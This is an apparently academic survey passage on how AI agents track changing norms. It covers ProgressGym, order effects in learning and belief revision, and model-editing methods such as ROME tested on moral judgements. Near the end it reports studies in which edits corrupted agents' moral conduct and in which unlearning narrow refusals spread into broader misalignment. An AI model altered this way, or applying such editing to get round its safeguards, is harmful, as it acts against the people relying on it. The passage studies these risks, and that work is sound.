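The kidney study covers laypeople's individual preferences over two weeks. Changes in norms are easier to follow in one respect, because a community can announce them. If the robot knows that the manager has dropped the knocking rule, it can switch at once and still treat a nurse's forgetfulness as noise. It can use a different learning rate for each, but it needs to know who said what and with what authority, and collections of moral verdicts tend to leave that information out.

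### ProgressGym

Moral change is easier to distinguish from a person's passing mood over centuries, although the records are much poorer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for whether training methods can keep up with change on that scale. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The resulting 18 historical models stand in for the people of their time.

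A questionnaire of 5,104 questions reduces each model's answers to 19 numbers, which cover moral rules, values and worldviews. The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, and is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. There are three tasks:

- Follow: the AI sees each century's preferences in turn and has to match that century. Full marks are 8.
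- Predict: the AI sees the same preferences but scores by its similarity to later centuries as well, with more weight on those further ahead. Full marks are 45.
- Coevolve: the AI also influences the people. At each step, the model standing in for them trains on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI's answers. The score, again out of 45, depends on how close this model comes to later centuries.

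Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. A lifelong method trains the AI on the current century's preferences, either continuing from its last version (iterative) or restarting from the original (independent). An extrapolative method forecasts a later century's preferences and trains the AI on the forecast. Each method used one of two standard training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the AI to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the AI on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate model.

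| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order forecast, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Second-order forecast, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

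With DPO, copying present norms matched future norms slightly better than forecasting them. With RLHF, the second-order forecast did best, but some RLHF scores mainly reflect damage from repeated training. In some rounds the damaged model could no longer answer the questionnaire sensibly, and those rounds scored zero. On Coevolve, both forecasting methods failed with RLHF. The available scores range from 36.5 to 39.0, and the second-order forecast with DPO scored narrowly highest.

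The forecasts themselves are crude. Write +1 if a century prefers the first of two answers and −1 if it prefers the second. A first-order forecast continues the latest change in a straight line, so a move from −1 to +1 becomes +3, an even stronger preference. The second-order forecast fits a curve through the last three centuries and reads it two centuries ahead. By the paper's general formula, that value is

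6 × (latest) − 8 × (previous) + 3 × (the one before).

If a society changes its mind once and keeps the new view, the three values are −1, +1 and +1, and the forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong return to the old view. After the abolition of slavery, for example, the forecast would be strong renewed support for slavery.

Such a method can outperform others, which suggests that the tests do not depend much on getting the changes right. On some moral dimensions, the models for different centuries are very similar. An AI that never updated might therefore do well on Follow, but the results do not include one for comparison. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory, and ran the tests only on the smaller models.

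Qiu and colleagues also say that the historical models have a limited ability to reflect historical values. The models began as modern models, and another modern model, Mistral-7B, cleaned the texts and put old English into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model replied that in many monarchies people consider the king to be God's appointee, which is more like an encyclopedia entry than the view of a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues add that nearly all the text is in English and that the mix of sources changes over time. A century with more legal documents could therefore appear to have different values even if its values were the same.

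### Work since ProgressGym

Other researchers have since trained models on old text from the start. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion weights on text from before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes another, Talkie, with 13 billion weights and a cutoff of 1930. It also warns that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably. For the Follow task, a sequence of models would be more useful than a single one, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions such a family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Chronologic* (2026) notes, however, that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

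The worry behind Coevolve has led to work on people who use chatbots now. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, and they mistake this for independent confirmation. In the paper's mathematical model, a group becomes confident in a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the chatbot's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the chatbot, is more than 1. With 100 users, this happens when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself.

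They also looked for signs of this feedback loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and the researchers are not certain what caused the drops. This is some evidence for a feedback loop, but only weak evidence about norms, because the topics people raise with a chatbot are not the same as what they require of one another.

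### Is later better?

ProgressGym promises "a Millennium of Moral Progress" in its full title but describes its approach as value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of progress. These claims seem hard to reconcile. Predict and Coevolve give higher scores for being closer to later centuries, so whatever came later counts as better. If a century's writing became crueller, an AI that had anticipated the cruelty would get credit for progress.

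A benchmark needs some way of keeping score, and the shortcut provides one, but it works only for changes that we already approve of. Most people now think that abolishing slavery and inhumane punishments was an improvement. In the ProgressGym texts, the emphasis on religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls steeply after the seventeenth. By contrast, a believer and an atheist could agree that this trend occurred and still disagree about whether it shows progress.

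An agent can follow norms without judging which changes in them are good, because it only has to know which norms are in force. Forecasting norms, or nudging people towards better ones, requires that judgment, and the agent cannot derive it from historical text alone.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of forecasting. Extending a trend can strengthen or weaken ideas that people already have, but much moral progress seems to come from new ones. They suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy instead of extending trends. The care home's change from knocking to a soft light is a small example of a new idea, since no one could have predicted the light from records of how often the staff had knocked.

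## When should the order of lessons matter?

Suppose the care home introduced its knocking rule on 1 March and replaced it with the soft light on 1 June. The order of enactment is the order in which these norms came into force. The order of presentation is the order in which an agent learns of them. The two orders are the same for a robot that was there for both announcements. A second robot arrives in July and reads the noticeboard from the top, where the newest notice hangs, so it learns about the light first and knocking second. If both robots follow the last lesson they received, the first will correctly use the light, but the second will wrongly knock, only because the older notice hangs lower on the board.

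Storing each notice with the day it takes effect solves this problem. To answer a question about a given day, each robot ignores notices that start after that day and follows the remaining notice with the latest date. Both robots now use the light, because the answer depends on which notices they have and when those notices take effect, not on when the robots read them. If the home had started with the light and switched to knocking in June, both robots would knock.

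One date per notice is sometimes not enough. *Normative Change* distinguishes the period in which a rule belongs to a legal system from the period in which it has effects, and these periods can differ. A repealed rule may still govern events from before its repeal. If a resident's daughter complains in August that a nurse walked in without knocking in May, the robot should judge the nurse by the March rule. Annulling a rule can also change how earlier events should be judged. If the home finds in September that whoever signed the June notice had no authority to do so, the right judgment of events in July may change. The robot therefore needs to know when the home made a decision and which period the decision covers.

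### Counting, Bayes and moving averages

Most learning systems adjust numbers rather than sort notices. Suppose an agent hears one lesson that knocking is required, coded as 1, and one that it is forbidden, coded as 0.

An agent that counts reports ends with one on each side, whichever came first, because addition gives the same total in any order. Bayesian updating on independent evidence has the same property. Suppose the rule is fixed, the agent starts with even odds, and each report is right 80% of the time regardless of the others. A report of "required" multiplies the odds that knocking is required by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a report of "forbidden" divides them by 4. The odds return to even in either order. (Dempster's rule, another method for combining uncertain evidence, is also order-independent.)

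A moving average, like the assistant's estimate in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, does depend on order. With estimate m, new lesson x and learning rate r, each step is

m → m + r(x − m).

If the estimate starts at 0.5 and r = 0.5, each lesson moves the estimate halfway to the lesson's value. A lesson with value 1 raises the estimate to 0.75, and a lesson with value 0 then lowers it to 0.375. In the opposite order, the estimate falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.

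| Update rule | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports for "required" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian probability of "required" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving average, r = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Latest report only | 0 | 1 |

Order has little effect on a slow learner when there are only two opposite lessons, but it can matter much more when lessons arrive in blocks. Reversing two opposite lessons changes the moving average by r², which is only 0.01 at r = 0.1. With ten 1s and ten 0s at the same r, the estimate ends at 0.29 if the 1s come first and at 0.71 if the 0s do. New norms tend to arrive in blocks, since staff talk mostly about a rule in the week after they change it.

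If the nth lesson has r = 1/n, the moving average becomes a plain average and the order of lessons stops mattering. But if the home really did change its rule, an even split is wrong, and the agent that followed its latest report was right.

### Why gradient training depends on order

A neural network learns by small steps, each of which moves its weights in the direction that most reduces its error on the current examples. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, sets out the standard reason why these steps give different results in different orders. Let θ be the weights, η the step size, and ∇L_A the gradient for lesson A, the direction in which the error on A rises fastest. A step on A takes the weights to θ − η∇L_A. The network then computes its step on lesson B from this new position, where the gradient is approximately

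∇L_B − ηH_B∇L_A.

H_B, the Hessian, measures how B's gradient changes as the weights move. The second term exists only because A came first. Working out both orders and subtracting gives

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²(H_B∇L_A − H_A∇L_B).

The moving average is the simplest case. It is gradient training with a single weight m and an error of ½(m − x)², so the gradient is m − x and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives η²(x_B − x_A). With η = 0.5 and a lesson of 1 followed by a lesson of 0, this equals −0.25, which is exactly 0.375 − 0.625.

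The usual remedy for order effects is to shuffle the examples before each pass through the data, so that the effects largely cancel over time. This is impossible in continual learning, at least in its pure form, because the agent has to learn from earlier lessons before later ones are available.

LeDoux tested how much the order of training examples alone affects learning. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. Small networks with identical starting weights trained on the same 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all possible ones, in different orders. With a fresh shuffle on every pass, the network got 0.30% of unseen sums right after 5,000 passes. With one random order repeated on every pass, it reached 99.5% after 659 passes, and with a deliberately patterned order, it reached that level after 487 passes. When LeDoux sorted the sums by their answers, the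 network never did better than chance.

LeDoux also estimated how much of each pass's overall gradient came from the order of the data. Starting from the same weights, LeDoux trained the network on three reshuffled copies of the data and attributed to order the part of the real pass's gradient that was not shared with their average direction. This part made up 83–89% of the gradient's size under all four arrangements, including ordinary shuffling. Much of it is noise that later passes undo, so the result doesn't mean that order determines that share of what a network learns.

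The accuracy gap is huge, but LeDoux chose a task with too few examples for shuffled training to succeed, and ran the shuffled and sorted versions with only one random seed each. On an easier version with a smaller divisor and 26.5% of the sums, shuffled training succeeded as well, and a fixed order was merely about 20% faster. The arithmetic also has a repeating structure that almost any fixed order happens to reinforce. Norms have no obvious equivalent. The experiment is good evidence that order can decide what a network learns, and poor evidence about how often it does. (Researchers have measured order effects in training on values separately.)

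### A trace of when training happened

Moral-judgement models like Delphi have no dates in their training data, but training may still leave a trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model in six stages on questions and answers about famous people. They replaced the names with aliases so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. They asked the model about the aliases and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The average activations for the six stages lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier using these activations could distinguish aliases from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including aliases that were not in its own training data.

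The model could learn to report this trace. After a two-stage version of the training, the researchers trained it to say which stage an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on new aliases. After 30 further passes over all six sets mixed together, the classifier still distinguished the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

A robot could use such a trace to tell which of two conflicting norms is current only if its lessons had arrived in the order the norms were enacted. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier stages at the end, the people in that stage moved to the "most recent" end of the line, and training longer on a stage had a similar effect. So if the home ran a refresher in July using its old training material, the March rule would appear newest in the trace. The trace is much weaker for single items than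 for whole topics. When every person appeared in both of two stages with different questions, the classifier identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even this weak signal. The models had at most 8 billion weights and were learning invented aliases, and the study did not show that a model uses the trace unless trained to.

### Belief revision began with the repeal of laws

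Logicians studied repeal long before this. Tamargo et al. (2021) credit Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson with the first logical study of changes to a legal code. Alchourrón and Makinson distinguished adding a norm and everything that follows from it, rejecting old norms that conflict with a new one (amendment), and removing a norm along with whatever part of the code implies it (derogation). In 1985 they and Peter Gärdenfors generalised this work into AGM, a theory of belief revision named after their initials.

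The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out AGM's three operations on a set of beliefs K. Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes it. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

Revision has to satisfy a condition called Success, which requires an agent that revises its beliefs by p to believe p afterwards. For a single revision, this only means that the agent accepts what it hears. Over a series of revisions, the condition gives priority to the latest input. An agent that revises by "knocking is required" and then by "knocking is not required" must end up believing that knocking is not required. If the order is reversed, it must end up believing that knocking is required.

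Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that giving the newer input priority makes sense if the world may have changed between the two inputs, but not if it has stayed the same. If three friends each leave a phone message describing the same party, for example, the order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians may even prefer the older of two reports about an ancient event, because it is closer to what happened. Delgrande and colleagues instead propose assigning each item a level of reliability and combining them all, giving precedence to the more reliable ones. The latest item then overrides earlier ones only if there is some reason to trust it more.

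Repeated revision can also erase unrelated lessons. Under a much-disputed postulate from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, an agent that hears something contradicting an earlier input should end up as if it had never heard the earlier one. Suppose a new robot first learns "knock and disinfect your wheels" as a single instruction, and then "knocking is no longer required". The second lesson contradicts the first taken as a whole, so the robot would also forget to disinfect its wheels, which is a failure of locality. The approach of Delgrande and colleagues does not require this postulate, but it does imply the other postulates for repeated revision that they examined.

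In *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, Schwind and Konieczny explicitly require order-independence when newer information is no more reliable than older information. Their agents may reject a claim at first but will accept it after enough repetitions. This works well for reports about a stable norm but poorly for repeal. If a manager has reminded an agent eight times to knock and then drops the rule, one announcement should be enough.

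Belief revision is an awkward fit for norms in other ways. Governatori and Rotolo tried to use ideas from it to model the abrogation and annulment of laws, and reached a negative conclusion. The AGM theory of belief revision does not represent time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Governatori and Rotolo's 2010 model of legislation represents it explicitly, because changes to the law can be retroactive.

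### Would ignoring order make repeal impossible?

If lessons are undated, an agent that ignores their order cannot tell which rule repealed the other. Suppose one home requires knocking and later forbids it, while another forbids knocking and later requires it. Robots at the two homes hear the same two lessons, "required" and "forbidden", in opposite orders. An order-independent update rule must give both robots the same verdict, so at least one of them will be wrong, regardless of model size.

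Adding dates answers the objection, because the two robots no longer receive the same lessons. The first home's robot learns "required from 1 March" and "forbidden from 1 June", and the second home's learns "forbidden from 1 March" and "required from 1 June". An update rule can then ignore the order of presentation and still give each robot the right verdict. In a footnote, Delgrande and colleagues credit Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern with the general principle that the truth of the statements has to stay fixed, even if the world changes. In the first home, "knocking is required" stopped being true in June, but "the home required knocking on 1 April" will always be true.

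An agent can also use dates to tell a correction from a change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She can conclude that there is no magazine if she hears that there is a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. Likewise, a nurse who says "we don't knock here" may mean either that the robot misunderstood the March rule or that the home has since dropped it. The robot should stop knocking either way, but its answer to the complaint about May depends on which she meant.

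In the AGM model of belief revision, removing a belief the agent doesn't hold changes nothing. A robot that hears of a repeal before it hears of the rule therefore deletes nothing, and when it later learns the rule, it applies it as if it were still in force. To avoid this, the robot must keep a record of the repeal, with its date and the name of the rule.

Knowing exactly when each rule was issued doesn't settle every conflict. *Normative Change* explains that lawyers prefer the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, and the more specific rule. Authority comes first, but lawyers have no settled way to choose between a later general rule and an earlier specific one. Suppose that in August, after a mishap, the home orders the robot never to enter an occupied room without a member of staff, and doesn't mention alarms. The new order is later, but the older instruction to enter at once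 when an alarm sounds is more specific. Somebody could get hurt whichever rule the robot follows, so its designers should have it ask the manager which one applies before an alarm sounds.

A new rule may also conflict with a combination of old ones. In the chapter's hypothetical code, one rule makes Brasília the capital and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Lawmakers could drop either old rule or both, but they can't tell which to drop from the new rule's date.

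### When order-robustness is a virtue

The order of lessons should matter only when it gives the agent information, missing from the lessons themselves, about the order in which the norms were enacted. An agent that disregards lesson order in that case ignores evidence it needs. Otherwise, it is an error for the agent to reach different final verdicts when the same lessons come in a different order.

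| Lessons | Does the order of hearing add information? | Order-robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Several reports of one unchanged norm | No | Virtue |
| Norms about separate matters | No | Virtue |
| A norm and an exception that states its own condition | No | Virtue |
| A norm and its reversal or repeal, both dated | No, the dates already give it | Virtue |
| Undated announcements, heard as the manager makes them | Yes | Defect |
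| Undated observations of behaviour while a norm is changing | Yes | Defect |
| Undated reports from an archive in unknown order | No | Virtue, but the current norm stays unknown |

Both defects are easy to fix. A robot that hears announcements or watches people as events happen can record the time of each lesson and then safely ignore the order in which lessons arrive. A system that learns from precedent can do the same with the dates of its cases. This fix doesn't work for the archive, because the time at which the robot reads a file doesn't indicate when the norm was in force. Gradient training on the archive may still produce a confident verdict that depends partly on the order of the files, so the robot should ask the manager instead.

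## Can one moral judgement be changed inside a trained model?

The manager can settle which rule is in force, but someone still has to update the robot. If the robot's verdicts come from a trained language model, retraining the whole model over one door rule would be excessive. Model editing methods are meant to change a model's answer to one question and leave its other answers alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three conditions for a successful edit. The model must give the new answer to the exact question (reliability). It must also give answers consistent with the edit when someone rewords the question or asks about something that depends on it (generality). It must answer unrelated questions as before (specificity, also called locality). Researchers developed these methods for facts,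 and most of the evidence is still about facts.

### Rewriting one entry in the weights

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats one layer of a language model as a lookup table. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose the layer by experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model became less likely to give the right answer, then restored its internal state one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers had a strong effect at one point in the sentence, the last token of the subject's name. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

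Suppose the home wants the model to complete "Knocking on a resident's door is" with "forbidden" instead of "polite". ROME would take three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on "Knocking on a resident's door" after various random openings, and average the numbers that reach the layer's weight matrix W at the last token, "door". Call the result k\*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output v\* from the layer that makes the model produce "forbidden", with a penalty for changing the model's general description of knocking.
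3. Write the entry. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*.

The new matrix is

W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*],

where C summarises the keys that the layer typically receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, hence "rank-one". Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by a fraction of the full change:

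s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*].

The edit applies almost fully to a phrase with s near 1 and hardly at all to one with s near 0. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, s is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. So a ROME edit spreads to phrases with similar keys, even if their meanings differ.

### Leaving the original weights alone

SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps its edits in a list outside the model. A small network called a scope classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls under each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers, using the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues also edited opinions, for example by storing an instruction that a chatbot's sentiment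 about vaccines should be positive. The chatbot's replies became favourable, although in one it called vaccines a good thing and disagreed with them in the next sentence.

A care home could easily inspect SERAC's list of edits, but would need to manage it carefully. The system uses only the most relevant edit, so a question about a closed door during an alarm would draw on either the knocking rule or the alarm rule, but not both. Deleting an edit restores the original model's answer, so deleting the knocking rule would make knocking optional only if the original model already treated it that way.

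Zheng and colleagues introduced in-context knowledge editing (IKE) in 2023. It puts the edit in the prompt, so it is a narrow form of learning from the prompt. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the prompt gives the new fact before the question, along with worked examples that show when to copy the new answer, when to update a related one and when to keep the old one.

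The usual comparisons are two kinds of further training. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights until it gives the new answer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

### CounterMoral

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested all five methods on moral judgements. GPT-4 generated 300 specific actions for each of four ethical frameworks: deontology (rules and duties), care ethics (relationships and people's needs), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (effects on well-being). A smaller set has 30 broad actions for each framework. Every action has a usual judgement and an unusual one to replace it. For example, the usual judgement is that cheating on an exam illustrates "dishonesty", and the replacement is that it illustrates "creativity".

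GPT-4 also wrote test prompts for each edit: ten that reword the action, ten that reword the verb, and ten about neighbouring actions whose judgement should stay the same. The main experiments made one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL. These are the results for the 1,200 specific actions:

| Method | Exact prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change in neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
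| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |

The first three columns of scores show how often the model gave the new judgement. The last shows the average change in a word's probability, so lower is better.

Every method except fine-tuning almost always produced the new judgement. But the fine-tuning changed only one layer and used the software's default settings. Those settings may explain its score of 0.63, because when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of the same model on single facts, it gave the new answer 99.6% of the time. LoRA, which is also a form of fine-tuning, had the best scores for rewording. The results are therefore weak evidence against further training in general.

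ROME struggles with reworded actions because of how it writes an edit. For example, the dataset rewords "Stealing from a store" as "Shoplifting from a retail outlet". This changes the last token of the action from "store" to "outlet", which gives a different key and probably a much smaller s. Ripa and Davies give essentially the same explanation, that the reworded prompt no longer contains the phrase ROME used for the edit. Changing only the verb after the action does much less damage, because GPT-2 XL reads from left to right and the key depends only on the text up to the end of the action. ROME suits facts about the Space Needle because people nearly always call it by that name, whereas they can describe knocking on a door in many ways.

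On the broad actions, ROME's score for reworded actions was somewhat higher in a larger model, rising from 0.30 in GPT-2 XL to 0.47 in Llama-2-7b, a Meta model from 2023. At that score, a robot would still recognise its new rule in fewer than half of the ways of describing it, which is too few to be of much use.

Even the better methods gave very different results from one edit to the next. IKE averaged 0.81 and SERAC 0.75, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.37, which are not far below the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with those averages. Some edits must have carried over to nearly every rewording and others to very few. A care home could not assume that its next edit would work because the last one had.

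Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did best because moral reasoning is spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are. That may be true, but ROME's dependence on a fixed phrase explains its low score equally well. LoRA may also have scored highly because it taught the model to answer "creativity" after every action. Such a model would get full marks on the exact prompt and on both kinds of rewording, and only the test on neighbouring actions could reveal the problem.

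### Why the near-zero side effects prove little

Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers about neighbouring actions stayed the same. Every method got a perfect score, which they found uninformative, so they measured the change in probability instead. The new scores are close to zero, but small scores are likely with this measure because GPT-2 XL chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and a particular judgement word can start with a very low probability. If the probability of "dishonesty" falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, the word has become ten times less likely, but the score is only 0.0018.

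Another of Ripa and Davies's checks suggests that this happened. Before any editing, they subtracted the probability of each new judgement from the probability of the old one. The difference was largest for utilitarianism, which also had the largest side effects under every method except SERAC. Both the difference and the side effects were close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. The most likely reason is that many of the words started with almost no probability, so it could barely fall. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their locality test is limited.

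The same check showed that, before the edits, the model barely preferred the usual judgement to the unusual one in care ethics and virtue ethics, which supply half of the specific actions. For many of these actions, the edit was therefore closer to adding a judgement than to reversing one.

The judgements also don't match norms exactly. Cheating on an exam can be creative as well as dishonest, and someone who finds it creative may still think it forbidden. One utilitarian edit changes the effect of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism, though the funding could easily do both. CounterMoral measures which word or short phrase the model produces next, whereas the care home needs to know whether the model treats knocking as required, allowed or forbidden.

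GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions, so CounterMoral could not test whether an edit would persist through a conversation in which the model has to give reasons. Its rewordings also don't cover the consequences of the new judgement. Mitchell and colleagues included questions about consequences for facts. For instance, after an edit to who the British prime minister is, the model should change its answer to a true-or-false question about the previous prime minister. The equivalent question for the robot would be whether to correct a new nurse who knocks.

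In CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies made 30 or 300 edits at once using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles edits in bulk. The model gave the new judgement 86% of the time with 30 edits and 93% with 300. The larger number of edits may not explain the better result, because the 30 actions were broad and the 300 were specific. CounterMoral never applies edits one after another, so the experiment cannot measure forgetting or order spread.

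### Thousands of edits in a row

Research on editing facts has gone much further than research on editing moral judgements. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,000 edits, made one at a time, in several models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Methods that did not protect earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits. Those that did lasted for thousands but could still fail, and when they failed, both the edits and the model's general language ability deteriorated.

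Liu and colleagues avoided this by making each step give the same result as editing everything together. Write W₀ for the layer's original weights, kᵢ for the key of edit i, and rᵢ for the change in output that the edit calls for. The method keeps two running totals:

A = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …)

B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + …)

K₀ holds keys for existing knowledge, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the new edits and the existing knowledge count. The edited weights are W₀ + BA⁻¹. Because A and B are both sums, the edits give the same result in any order, apart from rounding errors. This guarantee requires every key and change to come from the original model. It covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers that the method treats independently. In many existing editors, changes to early layers alter the keys in later ones, so the result only approximately matches that of making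 all the edits together.

For norms, this order-robustness has the same drawback as the undated lessons described earlier. Suppose the home adds "knocking is required" and later "knocking is forbidden", with the same key but different target outputs v₁ and v₂. The sum of their squared errors is smallest at (v₁ + v₂)/2, so the method's target is halfway between the two rules, whichever came first. To reverse the rule, someone would have to subtract the old rule's terms from A and B before adding the new one's. This is mathematically possible, but only if the system records each edit and which earlier edit it replaces.

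On CounterFact, a standard set of factual edits, Qwen3-8B edited with this method gave the new answer for 98.8% of edits after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. On reworded prompts, the figures were only 54.4% and 49.0%. Locality scores were far lower, at 11.3% and 8.8%, but they are hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same test, because unedited models can also score low. Those in the next study, for example, scored only 27–48% for specificity on a different factual test.

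*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests up to two million edits, made in batches of 100. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B on one factual dataset, MEMIT scored zero even on the exact prompts used for the edits, while the researchers' own method, StableEdit, scored 87.4%. StableEdit rescales each update using running statistics from all the edits so far. With this kind of rescaling, later edits worked better in a model that had already received the earlier ones than in a model where editing began halfway through the sequence. This is encouraging for a system that has to keep learning, but it also means an edit's success can depend on the edits before it.

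None of this work concerns moral content. Ma and colleagues used general facts and one medical dataset, and Liu and colleagues used two factual datasets. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which also reports stable results over 10,000 edits, used the same two datasets as Liu and colleagues. The results show that small language models can take thousands of successive edits without breaking down, but they are weaker evidence that the models could take thousands of norms, because norms interact more than most facts do. For example, rules about knocking, alarms and privacy can all apply at the same door, whereas the capital of Peru has no bearing on the capital of Kenya.

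### When one change moves other judgements

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that moral edits spread. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, they edited language-model agents and tested them on moral scenarios from existing datasets. Edits could make an agent's conduct more beneficial or more harmful, and a single edit could also change how often the agent chose the moral answer in many other scenarios. ROME was among the methods that did this, despite its near-zero side effects in CounterMoral. The two studies used different models and edits, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But the agents' answers across many scenarios are a much better test of locality than small changes in the probability of a word.

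In the two Llama models examined more closely, judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and those about duties were harder. Newer commercial models generally resisted harmful edits in the prompt better than older ones, though the newest in the study date from 2025. Since the same procedure can improve or corrupt an agent, a care home would need to control who can edit the robot as strictly as it controls who can change its rules.

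The effects of further training can spread in a similar way. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area, and they also refused less in other areas. Much of the lost refusal behaviour, but not all of it, returned when the models were trained on examples of the refusals they were supposed to keep. The spread tended to be wider when the model's internal representation of the target area overlapped more with its representations of other areas. This comparison covers only two target areas, and refusing a request is not the same as judging an action. Still, the partial remedy works only if someone knows which other behaviour is at risk and has kept examples of it.

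An edit should also change some related verdicts. In the earlier example, a ban on noisy knocking should also rule out the handbell. But a ROME edit contains only the new verdict, not the reason for it, so the verdict on the handbell would change only if the handbell's key happened to be similar enough to the key for knocking.

### Values that a prompt can move, and values that resist

The effort an update takes may also depend on what it changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tried to shift ten broad values, such as achievement, security and tradition, in two small language models. They compared a prompt, step-by-step reasoning and partial fine-tuning, and looked for the least demanding method that shifted each value far enough. A prompt was enough in 12 of the 20 cases, two needed reasoning and five needed fine-tuning. In the last case, tradition in Qwen2.5-7B,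 the value did not shift far enough even with partial fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing it would take a new round of pretraining, but the shortfall was small. Fine-tuning moved the score by 0.23, and a shift of 0.26 counted as enough elsewhere.

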